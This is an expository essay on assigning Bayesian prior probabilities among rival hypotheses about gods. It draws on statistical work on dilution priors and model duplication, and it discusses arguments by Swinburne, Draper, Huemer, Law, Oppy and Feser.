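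If we spread probability smoothly over the degrees of goodness, *perfect* goodness gets zero on any scale, because it is a single point. But probability theory does not require us to spread all the probability smoothly. Suppose we wonder how brightly a lamp with a dimmer switch is shining in the next room. There are infinitely many possible settings, but people often leave lamps off or fully on, so we should put a good part of the probability on those two settings and spread the rest over the settings between them. A theist who thinks that a perfectly good being is more natural than one that is 93 percent good can likewise give the highest degree of goodness a probability above zero. If we spread the probability evenly over every degree, we assume from the start that she is wrong.

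## How statisticians handle near-copies of one hypothesis

Statisticians have the same trouble with lists when they choose among many models of the same data. A *statistical model* is a formula that predicts one quantity from others, such as people's blood pressure from their habits. Analysts often have thousands of candidate models, many of which are slight variations on a few formulas. If every model gets an equal share of the probability, the formula with the most variations gets the largest total.

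### One cause measured nine times

Suppose researchers want to know whether lack of sleep or salty food explains high blood pressure in a town, and assume that only one of them does. They have one measure of sleep and nine of salt, which come from nine questionnaires that differ by a few words. This gives them ten models, one for each measure.

With equal priors, each of the ten models gets 0.1, so salt starts with a probability of 0.9 only because the researchers asked about it with nine questionnaires, though nobody suspected it nine times as strongly as sleep. If they divide the probability between the two causes first, sleep gets 1/2 and the nine salt models share the other 1/2, which gives each of them 1/18. A tenth salt questionnaire would then reduce each salt model to 1/20 and leave sleep at 1/2.

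The choice of priors can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the data are three times as probable on the sleep model as on each of the nine salt models. If all ten models have equal priors, the odds of sleep to salt rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and salt is still 75 percent probable. If the two causes have equal priors, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and sleep is 75 percent probable.

The problem gets worse when a model can use several measures at once, as most can. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* that with *k* copies of a measure there are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to include at least one of them and only one way to leave them all out. For nine copies that is 511 to 1, so equal priors over models would make the researchers 99.8 percent sure that salt matters before they had seen any data.

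### George's dilution priors

The statistician Edward George proposed a remedy in 1999 and developed it in *Dilution Priors* (2010). A *dilution prior* aims to give equal probability to groups of similar models and divides each group's share among its members, so that adding a near-copy lowers the probabilities only within its own group. The name is confusing because "dilution" can also mean the problem itself, as in *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (2019).

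Chipman, George and McCulloch (2001), in *The Practical Implementation of Bayesian Model Selection*, illustrate the difference with two unrelated possible causes. Given the data, the model with only the first cause has a probability of 30 percent, the model with only the second has 40 percent, and the model with both has 20 percent. They then add a near-copy of the second cause. Under a dilution prior, the first cause alone stays at 30 percent, and the 40 percent splits about evenly among the second cause, its copy, and the two together. Under equal priors, the first cause alone drops to about 15 percent, and enough further copies could bring it arbitrarily close to zero, even if it were the only real cause.

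George warns that a dilution prior is unsuitable for comparing just two models, because their relative strength should not depend on whether a third is on the list. In the blood pressure example, sleep is nine times as probable as any single salt model, but only because salt has nine models. So if a believer splits one rival into nine and then finds her religion nine times as probable as each, that ratio does not support her religion.

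### What each method needs

The simplest method is to list the families of hypotheses and divide the prior probability among them before dividing it within each one. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that the economist Steven Durlauf and his colleagues did this in 2008, giving each theory, rather than each model, an equal share. Where models can combine several measures, Barbieri and colleagues get the same effect by lowering the chance that each copy enters a model. If each of nine copies has a 7.4 percent chance, there is a 50 percent chance that at least one enters.

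A second method arranges the possibilities as a tree of questions and divides the probability at each branch. Chipman, George and McCulloch did this for models that sort people into groups by yes-or-no questions. Their procedure picks a characteristic at random, such as age or sex, and then picks a dividing line at random. Age therefore gets no larger share of the probability than sex, even though age has many possible dividing lines and sex has only one.

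George's own proposals include a third method, which counts how often each model would fit random data best, so nearly identical models split the wins that one of them would have had alone. He also considers penalizing any model that contains overlapping measures. The penalty is easy to compute, but it has no effect in the blood pressure example, where each model has only one measure.

His last proposal gives each model a share proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Suppose the sleep model is at a distance of 1 from each of the nine salt models, and the salt models are at almost no distance from one another. The sleep model's sum is 9 and each salt model's is 1, so the shares are again 1/2 and 1/18, as they are when we divide by family. The two methods disagree when we add a third cause, such as lack of exercise, also at a distance of 1 from the rest. The sleep and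 exercise models then have sums of 10 and each salt model has a sum of 2, so the salt models together get 18/38, or 47 percent, while division by family would give them a third.

| Method | What the user supplies | Salt's share against sleep | Salt's share against sleep and exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for models | A list of models | 90% | 82% |
| Families first | A list of families | 50% | 33% |
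| Tree of questions | The questions and their order | 50% | 25% to 50% |
| Best fit to random data | Every model's predictions | 50% | 33% |
| Penalty for overlap | How closely the measures agree | 90% | 82% |
| Sum of distances | A distance between every two models | 50% | 47% |

The range in the tree's last column comes from the order of the questions. If the first question is "salt or something else?", salt gets half. If it is "sleep or something else?", salt and exercise share the other half.

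Grouping into families is also crude when similarity comes in degrees. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, consider one item far away from three that lie close together. If the three are equally far from one another, each gets 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two form a subfamily and get 1/8 each, while the third gets 1/4. The shares differ even when the three are so close together that nobody could tell the two arrangements apart.

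Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, avoid such jumps by trying every threshold for what counts as "close" up to some maximum, dividing by family at each one, and averaging the results. They want to stop campaigns from flooding a news feed with rewordings of one post, and they prove that a campaign's gain has a limit that does not depend on how many rewordings it produces. The method still needs a definition of the distance between two posts, which they leave "entirely open".

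### No agreed default

Statisticians have not settled on one way to divide prior probability among models, even when the models are well defined and data are plentiful. A popular rule, due to Harold Jeffreys, gives every possible number of causes the same probability, then splits it equally among the models with that number. Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026), in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*, show why this rule replaced giving every model the same probability. If a million genes might affect a disease, the older method makes it about 95 percent probable that between 499,000 and 501,000 of them do. In a study of 4,088 genes, Jeffreys's rule clearly picked out one gene and ruled out the great majority, while the older method left most genes with a probability near 50 percent.

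Under Jeffreys's rule, the model containing every possible cause gets a whole size's share of the prior probability, because it is the only model of its size. In a study of childhood obesity with 47 possible causes, that model came out as the most probable, which Berger and colleagues consider incompatible with what scientists believed beforehand. They examined six replacements for the rule and could not recommend any of them for general use. Ghosh (2025), in *On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control*, likewise found in simulations that no single prior was best in every situation.

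The same rules give very different answers about gods. If each of four characteristics can be finite or infinite, there are 16 possible kinds of god, and if at most one god of each kind exists, there are 65,536 possible combinations. If every combination is equally probable, the probability that there are between six and ten gods is 79 percent, and the probability that there is exactly one is 0.02 percent. Under Jeffreys's rule, every number of gods from zero to sixteen has a probability of 1/17, so the probability of exactly one god rises to about 6 percent, the same as the probability of all sixteen.

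### Gods and generators in families

Dividing prior probability by family still removes some bad arguments on both sides. Lataster's gods who know *x* facts, *x* + 1 facts and so on differ about as much as the salt questionnaires do. If they form one family, listing a googol of them lowers their rivals' prior probability no more than listing one does.

Nearing's universe generators should get the same treatment, since their descriptions differ in a single number. He gave theism and three generators 1/4 each. Dividing first between theism and mindless generators gives theism 1/2 and each generator 1/6. If the evidence has a probability of 0.5 on theism, theism's posterior is then 44 percent instead of the 21 percent that Nearing's priors give. Adding generators of any kind could not bring it below a third, even if they all made the evidence certain, because together they would have a prior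 of only 1/2. Listing a thousand versions of theism would not raise theism's posterior either, since they would share its prior of 1/2.

Dividing the prior probability by family does not remove the advantage that Nearing's generators get from being tailored to the evidence. Removing it requires a separate objection to tailoring. He defines the generators so that they always make the evidence more probable than theism does. If the evidence has a probability of only 0.01 on theism, it averages about 0.30 on his three generators, and theism ends at about 3 percent even when the two families start with equal probability.

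A critic can also dispute how the hypotheses are grouped into families. Lataster could say that a god who knows every fact belongs in the same family as the gods who know *x* facts and *x* + 1 facts, as the upper end of the series. Classical theism would then be one entry among a googol. A theist will answer that unlimited knowledge is a different kind of thing from a very large stock of facts, and so needs its own family. If the two families have equal prior probability, classical theism gets half of their total. George's method gives no reason to prefer either grouping.

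Small judgements of similarity also affect the prior probabilities. Suppose naturalism gets half the probability, and Judaism, Christianity and Islam share the other half. If the three religions are equally similar, each gets 1/6. If Judaism and Islam are grouped as a closer pair because both hold that God is a single person, Christianity gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. Christianity's share rises only because it is less similar to the other two, which is no evidence that it is true.

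### When rivals predict alike but differ in what matters

Statisticians can usually check whether two models are near-copies, because near-copies make nearly the same predictions. Barbieri and colleagues use this criterion to group models into "model collectives". Models belong to the same collective if each contains at least one copy of the repeated cause and their other causes are the same. With a suitable prior for the size of the effects, any set of data is almost equally probable under every model in a collective, however many copies the model contains.

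This criterion suits people who want forecasts. If two questionnaires predict blood pressure equally well, a doctor can use either. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) notes that strong correlations among possible causes make it harder to tell which ones matter, but not harder to predict new cases. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* reports that Mathias Moser and Paul Hofmarcher compared equal priors with two alternatives. All three predicted about equally well but gave individual causes very different probabilities.

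The statisticians' test groups hypotheses in the wrong way for a believer who wants to know which god exists. The ten gods in the earlier example all made an orderly universe equally probable. If that is the only evidence, they are copies of one hypothesis by this test and should share one family's probability. But one of them might reward worship after death and another punish it, a difference that matters to anyone who worships either.

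Grouping hypotheses by their predictions can even put a god and a godless world in the same family. A hypothetical mindless generator could give every possible observation exactly the probability that theism gives it. The two hypotheses would then make identical predictions, but grouping them together would be absurd when the question is whether there is a god.

Some statisticians avoid priors over models. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes *stacking*, which weights models by how well their combined forecasts do on data the models have not seen, and calls it "immune to model duplication". Stacking does not help us choose among hypotheses about different gods that make the same predictions, since any way of dividing the weight among them produces the same forecast.

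The alternative is to group gods by what their descriptions say, which requires deciding which differences are large. Whether a god knows one extra fact seems trivial, and the number of gods does not, but many cases are harder, and people of different religions will judge them differently. Barbieri and colleagues face a similar choice with a group of closely related genes. Equal priors are correct for someone who thinks each gene has its own even chance of mattering, but someone who thinks only the group as a whole has an even chance should treat it as one gene. Choosing between these views requires knowledge of genes. Likewise, a theist who puts a perfect being in a family of its own needs a reason based on the hypothesis itself, such as that it is simpler than hypotheses about limited gods.

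## Whether some gods start out more probable than others

A theist who wants to treat a perfect being as a separate category, instead of as one of many possible gods, has to say what sets it apart. Richard Swinburne answers that it is simpler. He thinks a single god with unlimited power and knowledge has a higher prior probability than a god with some particular limit or a group of gods. If he is right, such a god can be more probable than its rivals by the high ratio that Schellenberg's argument requires, even when they all make the evidence equally probable.

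### One author or three

In *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe*, Swinburne (2010) gives four criteria for a probable explanation. The evidence should be likely if the explanation is true and unlikely if it is false. The explanation should also fit with whatever else we know, be simple, and have a small *scope*, meaning that it does not claim too much. Simplicity and scope belong to the hypothesis itself, so they determine its prior. Swinburne thinks simplicity matters more than scope, because scientists accept theories about the whole universe if the laws are simple enough.

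Suppose a librarian finds three pages of one philosophical argument in similar handwriting. One person may have written all three. Or three philosophers with similar handwriting may have thought of the same argument independently, and only page one of the first manuscript, page two of the second and page three of the third have survived. Either hypothesis would lead us to expect these pages, and both are equally large claims about who wrote them. Without further information, though, a single author is obviously more probable.

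Swinburne's other example is a theory that agrees with general relativity about everything astronomers have observed but switches to different equations tomorrow. No observation made so far can count against it, yet it is less probable than general relativity. Swinburne concludes that simplicity is evidence of truth.

He judges how simple a hypothesis is by counting its entities and properties, and the kinds of each. He also prefers properties that we can easily observe and laws with simple mathematics. One god is simpler than Hume's committee of gods in the number of entities.

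Swinburne also tries to reduce God's traditional attributes to a single property, as Poston (2020) explains in *The intrinsic probability of grand explanatory theories*. On this account, God is a being of pure, limitless intentional power, the kind of power we use whenever we do something on purpose. Such a being could do whatever it intended and would have the answer to any question it asked. No irrational desire could influence it, so it would do whatever it saw to be good.

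Langtry (2011), in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism*, thinks this argument is much weaker than Swinburne believes. He also objects that Swinburne has no workable account of what postulating a property involves, although many judgements of simplicity depend entirely on counting properties. Langtry does not decide whether theism is simple.

### Infinite speed

Swinburne compares a god of unlimited power to a particle with infinite speed. In a passage that the website Internet Infidels quotes, he says infinite speed is a simpler hypothesis than a speed of 301,000 kilometres per second. He thinks a finite limit "cries out for an explanation" of why it is exactly there, while the absence of a limit does not. Zero is as simple as infinity, but a being with no powers would not be a person, so on this argument unlimited power is the simplest power a person can have.

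He supports this with examples from the history of science. Medieval thinkers thought light travelled infinitely fast, and Newton thought the same of gravity, though a very large finite speed would have fitted their observations about as well.

Calum Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, collects the replies, many of them from the philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda. Not everybody accepted infinite speeds at the time, and those who did may have had other motives, such as not wanting to contradict Aristotle or admit that their measurements were imprecise. M. C. Bradley suggests that they were relying on ordinary experience, and Herman Philipse points out that Descartes thought of light as a kind of pressure. Gwiazda adds that Swinburne himself considers a state of infinite density physically impossible, so an infinite value can also be a sign of error.

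Both of Swinburne's historical examples also turned out to be false, since light and gravity travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second. That does not make the early preference unreasonable, because evidence can overturn a sensible prior, but two failures are a poor record for a rule that is supposed to point towards the truth.

Gwiazda also objects that Swinburne treats zero, one and infinity as equally simple, so a god with exactly one unit of power and knowledge would start out as probable as an unlimited god. This objection seems weak. A rod 1 metre long is also 100 centimetres long, so whether a god has "one unit" of power depends on the unit, whereas unlimited power is unlimited in any unit.

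Swinburne argues from mathematics that we can understand infinity without understanding some enormous number. Gwiazda answers that we can also understand an enormous number without understanding infinity, and Miller agrees. But Miller finds better support for Swinburne elsewhere in mathematics. When each term of a series is a fixed fraction of the one before, such as half, the formula for the sum of the infinite series is shorter than the formula for the sum of a limited number of terms. Miller also sees a difficulty that Swinburne does not mention. Mathematicians recognise an endless sequence of larger and larger infinities, so a god whose knowledge matched the smallest of them would have an arbitrary limit too.

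Swinburne could avoid this by saying that God has zero limits instead of infinite power. But Miller thinks power is a more natural thing to measure than the lack of it, and changing the scale brings back the cube factory problem, in which length and volume gave different probabilities.

### Swinburne's sample numbers

Gwiazda also criticized how Swinburne divides the probability. He assumed that the priors of God and the rival explanations of our world must add up to 1. Since Swinburne considers God far more probable than the rivals, God's prior would then be close to 1 before we consider any evidence.

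Swinburne (2011), in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, replies that the prior probabilities must also cover the possibility that our kind of world does not exist. There might have been a different kind of world without a god, or nothing at all, which he considers by far the most probable beforehand.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of our kind of world | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
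|---|---|---|---|---|
| God | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 91% |
| First rival | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.0005 | 9% |
| Second rival | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.2% |
| A different godless world | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Nothing | about 0.984 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The table omits a third rival, which he gives only "a very small number". The existence of our world rules out the last two rows, which raises God's probability from 1 percent to about 91 percent.

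Gwiazda also objected that if God had an even chance of making our world, the world's prior probability must be at least half of God's, which he thought far too high for something so complicated. Swinburne is right to reject this objection, because a simple cause can raise the probability of a complicated result. For example, if there is a 1 percent chance that a machine will print the first thousand digits of pi, that string has a probability of at least 1 percent, however complicated it looks.

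Swinburne offers the figures only to show that his view is consistent, and they depend on there being few serious rivals. If there were ten rivals, each as probable as the first, their products would add up to 0.005, the same as God's, and God's probability would fall to about 50 percent. With a hundred such rivals, it would be about 9 percent.

### One unlimited god against many limited ones

The philosopher Mark Wynn, whom Miller quotes, argues that there are that many possible limited designers. He grants that an unlimited designer is more probable than any one limited designer. But there is only one way to have every power and there are endless ways to fall short, so he thinks the designer is more probably one of the limited ones.

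This repeats Schellenberg's arithmetic, and as with Lataster's infinite list, counting the entries does not settle the matter, because the first can still have as large a share of the probability as all the rest together. Miller himself answers that scientists already accept distributions of this kind when they accept a law of nature.

The law that all electrons have the same charge has infinitely many rivals, such as "all but one do" and "all but two do", and each should get some probability. Many of these rivals fit every observation so far, because the exceptions could be electrons that nobody has examined. Those observations cannot change the odds between the law and such rivals. So anyone who now thinks the law more probable than not must have given it a higher prior than all of those rivals combined.

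Poston endorses this reasoning, and it defeats the claim that one simple hypothesis must be outweighed by endlessly many complicated ones. It is less clear that "God can do everything possible" resembles a law of nature. We have found many laws that seem to hold without exception, but every agent we have met has limits. Swinburne could reply that we are setting priors before any evidence, so our experience of agents does not count. But then our experience of laws does not count either, and the theist has to defend the preference for unlimited agents without appealing to it.

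### Three measures of simplicity

Miller (2018), in *The intrinsic probability of theism*, surveys what philosophers of science mean by simplicity and sorts the proposed measures into scope, parsimony and elegance. He uses "intrinsic probability" to mean a hypothesis's prior probability before any evidence.

A hypothesis with greater scope makes more claims, so it has more ways to be wrong. Theism seems to do badly here because it specifies exact degrees of power, knowledge and goodness, though it does better if one attribute implies the others. Miller also points out that adding an afterlife or an incarnation to theism lowers its prior probability to the extent that theism does not lead us to expect the addition.

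Most philosophers agree that, for the sake of parsimony, theories should postulate few *kinds* of thing, but they disagree about whether the *number* of things matters. Physicists accept billions of atoms that nobody will ever detect. This weakens Swinburne's case against polytheism, because ten gods may all be of one kind. It does not defeat the case, since the hypothesis that a work had three authors seems worse than the hypothesis that it had one, although both involve only people.

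Philosophers also dispute whether theism adds a new kind of thing. Swinburne says that God is a person and we already know about persons. Miller adds that before any evidence every kind is equally new. He concedes that atheism seems more parsimonious than theism, but he does not know whether this puts theism's intrinsic probability at 0.49, at 0.1 or lower. He denies that theism is complicated just because God would probably create many other things, since Newton's laws are simple despite having a huge number of complicated consequences. Dawkins thinks that God's mind must be extremely complex. Miller replies that part of a brain's complexity is physical, which God's mind would lack, and that even a complex god need not make theism a complex theory.

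Elegance is harder to measure, because how briefly we can state a theory depends on the language. "The greatest possible being" is short, but only because English has the word "great". Miller thinks nobody has an objective way to translate "God exists" into the artificial languages that some theorists use to measure length.

Even if we agreed on how to measure simplicity, we would still have to ask why simple theories should more often be true. Poston raises this question about Swinburne's preference for observable properties. Swinburne uses that preference to explain why we should believe that emeralds are green and not "grue", meaning green until some future date and blue afterwards. We can see that a stone is green just by looking, but to tell whether it is grue we must also know the date. Poston replies that this makes the green hypothesis easier to check, which is no reason to think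 it true. The preference also works against theism, since nobody can observe God in the way we observe physical things.

Swinburne can still ask what, if not simplicity, rules out the hypothesis that emeralds are grue or the theory that general relativity will stop holding tomorrow. We do need some preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. But a preference for laws that stay the same over time would rule out both, and it has no bearing on whether a creator's power has limits.

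Poston therefore appeals to explanation instead of simplicity. He thinks a basic theory is implausible if it includes a finite limit with no deeper reason behind it. This leaves three serious candidates: theism, naturalism and *axiarchism*, the view that the universe exists because it is good that it should. He accepts that there may be more, but even with ten candidates, theism would have a prior of 1/10, which is high enough for evidence to make theism probable.

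Poston excludes limited gods too quickly. In Zoroastrianism, the good creator, Ahura Mazda, has an uncreated enemy, Angra Mainyu, who has great but limited power. Poston argues that if we spread probability evenly over all the limits Angra Mainyu's power might have, the probability that he exists is zero. But the low probability that any particular suspect committed a burglary doesn't show that there was no burglar. Poston's reasoning would also rule out light having a finite speed, since that speed could have been any of infinitely many values.

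### Draper's low priors argument

Paul Draper thinks that theism's prior is very low. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism* (2017), he compares classical theism, which he calls "omni-theism", with *source physicalism*. This is the view that the physical world existed first and caused minds to exist. The argument has two premises:

1. The evidence as a whole does not support omni-theism more strongly than it supports source physicalism.
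2. Source physicalism has a prior, before any evidence at all, many times as high as that of omni-theism.

It follows that source physicalism is many times more probable than classical theism, so classical theism is very probably false. If the ratio is *N* to 1, classical theism has a probability of at most 1/(*N* + 1). Source physicalism need not be probable, because another hypothesis may be more probable than both.

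Draper supports the second premise by comparing source physicalism with its opposite, *source idealism*, the view that the mental world existed first and caused the physical world. He argues that the two views are equally specific, coherent and elegant, and differ only about what caused what, so they should have equal priors. Classical theism is a version of source idealism which adds that there is a single mind, and that it is eternal, morally perfect, and unlimited in power and knowledge.

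Suppose each of these four additions has an even chance of being true, given source idealism and the additions before it. By the conjunction rule, classical theism then gets 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16 of source idealism's prior. Source physicalism is 16 times as probable as classical theism, whose probability is therefore at most 1/17, or about 6 percent. But if unlimited power brings the other attributes with it, as Swinburne holds, only one factor of 1/2 may apply. Source physicalism is then twice as probable as classical theism, and the limit rises to 1/3.

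Poston thinks theism should get the "lion's share" of source idealism's probability, because he finds it utterly mysterious that the basic fact about reality should be, for example, two limited minds. Draper also counts theism's controversial assumptions about morality against it. Poston answers that these assumptions are necessary truths if they are true at all, and so add nothing to what theists must postulate. That helps someone who already knows they are true, but anyone else has to allow for the chance that they are false.

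Even if classical theism got all of source idealism's prior probability, its prior would only equal that of source physicalism. Unless the evidence favours theism, the probability of theism could then be no higher than one half, so the first premise also matters. Draper does not deny that some facts favour theism, but he objects that theists stop at a general fact and overlook more specific facts about the same subject.

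| General fact, which may favour theism | More specific fact, which Draper thinks favours source physicalism |
|---|---|
| The universe is complex | The complexity arose from a much simpler early universe and a few kinds of particle |
| There is consciousness | Conscious states depend heavily on events in the brain |
| The universe can support intelligent life | It is not teeming with intelligent life, and the best we know of is human |
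| There are moral agents | Many live in conditions that limit their freedom and encourage wrongdoing |
| People have experiences that seem to be of God | Many never do, and those who do have usually had contact with a theistic religion |

If a general fact favours theism by a factor of ten and the more specific fact then favours source physicalism by the same factor, the two cancel. Draper is right that a fair comparison includes both kinds of fact, though the size of the factors is a matter of judgement.

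However, source physicalism is also a general hypothesis. It does not specify which physical things came first or what laws they obeyed. Leaving these details open accounts for some of its large prior, but it also lowers its likelihood, which is an average over many versions, most of which might contain no minds at all. On the figures above, the evidence would have to be 16 times as likely under classical theism as under source physicalism to make the two equally probable.

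Draper's argument targets only classical theism. It leaves source idealism, which covers most other gods who might have created the physical world, with the same prior probability as source physicalism.

### Huemer and Adelstein

Michael Huemer (2025), in *The Probability of God*, takes a similar position on different grounds. He was commenting on a debate between the atheist Matt Dillahunty and Matthew Adelstein, who had suggested that theism's prior is not too low and that its probability on the evidence is above 50 percent. Huemer thinks fine-tuning is a reasonable argument for an intelligent designer, but that the designer, if there is one, is not all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. He gives a God with those three attributes a lower probability than Adelstein does, both before and after the evidence.

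One of Huemer's reasons bears directly on Swinburne's analogy. He asks where an object would end up if it travelled at infinite speed for one second. There is no such place, so he concludes that infinite speed is impossible. He suspects that infinite power may be impossible in the same way. He also mentions the argument that a perfectly good being must do the best it can, which it could not do if every possible world had a better alternative. If any of these arguments were sound, a perfect being would have a prior probability of zero, but Huemer admits that they are all controversial.

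In *Theism Isn't So Crazy*, Adelstein replies to the worry about infinity that an all-powerful being only has to be able to bring about every possible state of affairs, not possess an infinite quantity of anything. This describes unlimited power better than Swinburne's comparison with speed does.

Adelstein, who describes himself there as about 50/50 on whether God exists, does not know how to measure simplicity, so he sets his prior for theism by dividing his confidence among different measures. Theism does badly on some, such as the length of a mathematical description, and well on others, because it postulates one simple thing, unlimited perfection. If someone gives a 10 percent chance to measures on which theism has a prior of 10 percent, and theism has a prior of zero on the rest, its overall prior is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. Adelstein settles on "maybe 1%".

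The method is sound, and it is a good reason not to start a perfect being at a probability of one in a googol. But it applies equally to other gods. A person who is unsure how to measure simplicity should also allow for measures on which a limited god, or a mind with no moral aims, counts as simple. So the method supports giving a perfect being a non-negligible prior probability, but not a higher one than its rivals.

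Adelstein also raises the prior because most people, including many brilliant ones, believe in God. But widespread belief is evidence that should count only once, and he counts it again when he lists it among the facts that theism explains.

A reader questioned whether theism is the simpler description. He proposed a godless reality containing every possible physical theory with every possible starting condition. He granted that this description might be longer than "an infinitely perfect being", but it is also much less ambiguous, which makes the two hard to compare, the same difficulty Miller found with elegance.

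### An all-powerful evil god

Some rivals are as unlimited as the God of classical theism. The best known is a creator who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly evil. Philosophers have discussed such a being since at least the 1960s, and Stephen Law made it famous in 2010 with his "evil-god challenge".

Law points out that almost everyone rejects the evil god, and that the obvious reason is that the world contains too much love, laughter and beauty. But the world also contains a great deal of agony. If the good things rule out an evil god, the bad things should rule out a good one.

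Theists explain why a good god would allow bad things, and Law reverses their explanations. If a good god might allow cruelty because free will is valuable, an evil god might allow kindness because only free people can be guilty of cruelty. He might let us love our children so that we can grieve for them, and give us health so that we will feel its loss.

The usual arguments for God do not distinguish a good god from an evil one either. A first cause or a designer of the physical constants could be good or evil. Graham Oppy, in *God, God\*, and God’*, adds that religious experiences and miracles fit both, because an evil god would have every reason to deceive us into thinking he is good. If all this is right, the Bayes factor between the two gods is close to 1, and the odds between them stay close to the prior odds.

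So a theist needs a reason to give one god a higher prior probability than its rivals. Swinburne argues from the link between knowledge and motive. If knowing that something is good makes one want to do it, an all-knowing being wants to do good, and only some contrary desire could make it act badly. An evil god would need this extra desire, which lowers its prior probability. Oppy considers a stronger version of the argument, on which an all-knowing evil god is impossible because it would know every moral truth and yet never be moved by one.

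Oppy does not find this decisive. Followers of Hume hold that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and other philosophers deny that there are any moral truths to know. Even if the argument works, he says, the critic can instead propose a being that is as much like God as possible except that it is perfectly evil. It would have gaps in its moral knowledge but still be very powerful and knowledgeable. Oppy thinks the case for this being is about as good as the case for the first one, and that the critic can propose others if it fails. Someone who accepts Swinburne's preference for the unlimited could count the gaps against this being, so the dispute again depends on whether that preference is justified.

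Poston's second asymmetry draws on Augustine's view, which he leans towards, that evil is a lack or corruption of something good rather than a thing in its own right. An evil god would then be a corrupted being, with a limit that nothing explains. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that agony is as real as pleasure, since a being that wants agony does not seem to lack anything except goodness.

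Poston also cites Miller for arguments that a good god has a significantly higher prior than an evil one. Miller's survey mentions two ways to derive all of God's attributes from a single one, either unlimited power or perfection. Either derivation would make the evil god more complicated, because his malice would have to be added separately. Gwiazda disputes the derivation from power. As for perfection, "the worst possible being" is as short a description as "the greatest possible being", so brevity alone does not favour the good god.

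These arguments give a theist some reason to think a good god more probable than an evil one, but Draper's *aesthetic deism* is a more serious rival. On this hypothesis, the creator has the same power and knowledge as the God of classical theism but cares more about beauty than about morality. Such a creator would resemble a playwright who wants an interesting story, and interesting stories contain struggle and suffering as well as happiness.

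Suppose that one of these three gods exists, that simplicity makes the good god five times as probable as either of the others, and that the mixture of good and bad is twenty times as probable if the creator is the playwright.

| God | Prior weight | Likelihood of the mixture | Weight × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly good | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 19% |
| Perfectly evil | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4% |
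| The playwright | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 77% |

The good god is much more probable than the evil one but less probable than the playwright. A theist who thinks that God has good reasons to allow suffering will raise the likelihood of the evidence given a good god. If she raises it to 0.2, the good god becomes five times as probable as the playwright. Swinburne would also lower the playwright's prior, because he thinks a being that knows what is best and does something else must have a bad desire. Draper replies that on most theories of motivation one can know what is good without wanting it, so he sees no reason to give the playwright a lower prior.

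Oppy concludes that such rivals are more useful for resisting arguments for God than for attacking belief in God. An atheist can use them to resist such an argument because the good god, the evil god and many others look equally simple and equally contrived to him. Oppy compares this to the way most of us regard tea leaves, crystal balls and sheep's entrails as ways of predicting the future. A theist's other beliefs may lead her to judge God simpler and less contrived than the alternatives, and Oppy thinks she can be reasonable in doing so even if she cannot fully explain why. Her judgement does not, however, give anyone else a reason to share her prior.

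### Whether God belongs on the list

The philosopher Edward Feser thinks it is a mistake to compare God with other gods in this way. In Strange Notions' *Debunking the “One God Further” Objection*, he answers the "one god fewer" slogan by arguing that God does not belong to the same group as Zeus and Thor, even as a very impressive member. Feser uses "classical theism" for a more specific doctrine than the one Draper attacks. In Feser's doctrine, God is existence itself, rather than something that has existence, power and goodness as other things do, and everything else gets its limited existence from him.

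Feser compares the critic to someone who notices that every triangle he has seen has slightly crooked sides and concludes that the triangles of Euclid's geometry must have crooked sides too. Geometry books describe what it is to be a triangle, not one more triangle drawn unusually well, and drawn triangles fall short of that description. Likewise, Feser says, if Zeus existed, he would be a grand creature who depended on God, as we do.

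This is a good answer to the critic who lists Zeus as a rival. If Zeus would be a creature, then he and God could both exist, so the addition rule does not require their probabilities to sum to one or less. A believer may still have good reasons to reject Zeus, but she does not have to lower God's probability to give Zeus some.

The answer does not remove rivals that would themselves be ultimate. Source physicalism, axiarchism, the evil creator and the playwright all exclude Feser's God. So does Swinburne's God, if God must be either a person with unlimited power or existence itself. Feser acknowledges the disagreement and thinks modern philosophers who treat God as a person have departed disastrously from the tradition.

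Describing God as existence itself also does not make it more probable that such a being exists. A geometry book can describe a perfect triangle without showing that one exists. Feser relies on philosophical proofs to show that God exists, and someone who accepts those proofs does not need priors. But anyone who comes to believe in God by weighing evidence still has to decide how much prior probability to give each ultimate candidate.

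## What evidence can single out one god

Anyone who comes to believe in a particular god by weighing evidence, and who sees no reason to give any candidate a higher prior probability than the others, needs evidence that is more probable if that god exists than if one of its rivals does. How much more probable it must be depends on the number of rivals.

### The size of the task

Suppose that *n* gods share a family's probability equally, and that the evidence is *B* times as probable on one of them as on each of the others. By the arithmetic behind Schellenberg's bound, that god's share of the family's probability then becomes

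*B* ÷ (*B* + *n* − 1).

The share is one half when *B* equals *n* − 1. With 1,000 gods, the evidence must therefore be 999 times as probable if one particular god exists as if any one of the others does, for that god's share to reach one half. The last column of the table counts independent clues, each twice as probable if that god exists as if any one rival does.

| Gods | Factor needed for half | Factor needed for 90 percent | Clues needed for half |
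|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 81 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 8,991 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 8,999,991 | 20 |

The effects of independent clues on the odds multiply, so if each clue doubles the odds of one god against each rival, ten more clues are enough to make up for an increase from a thousand possible gods to a million. But ten newspapers that copied the same agency report would count as one clue.

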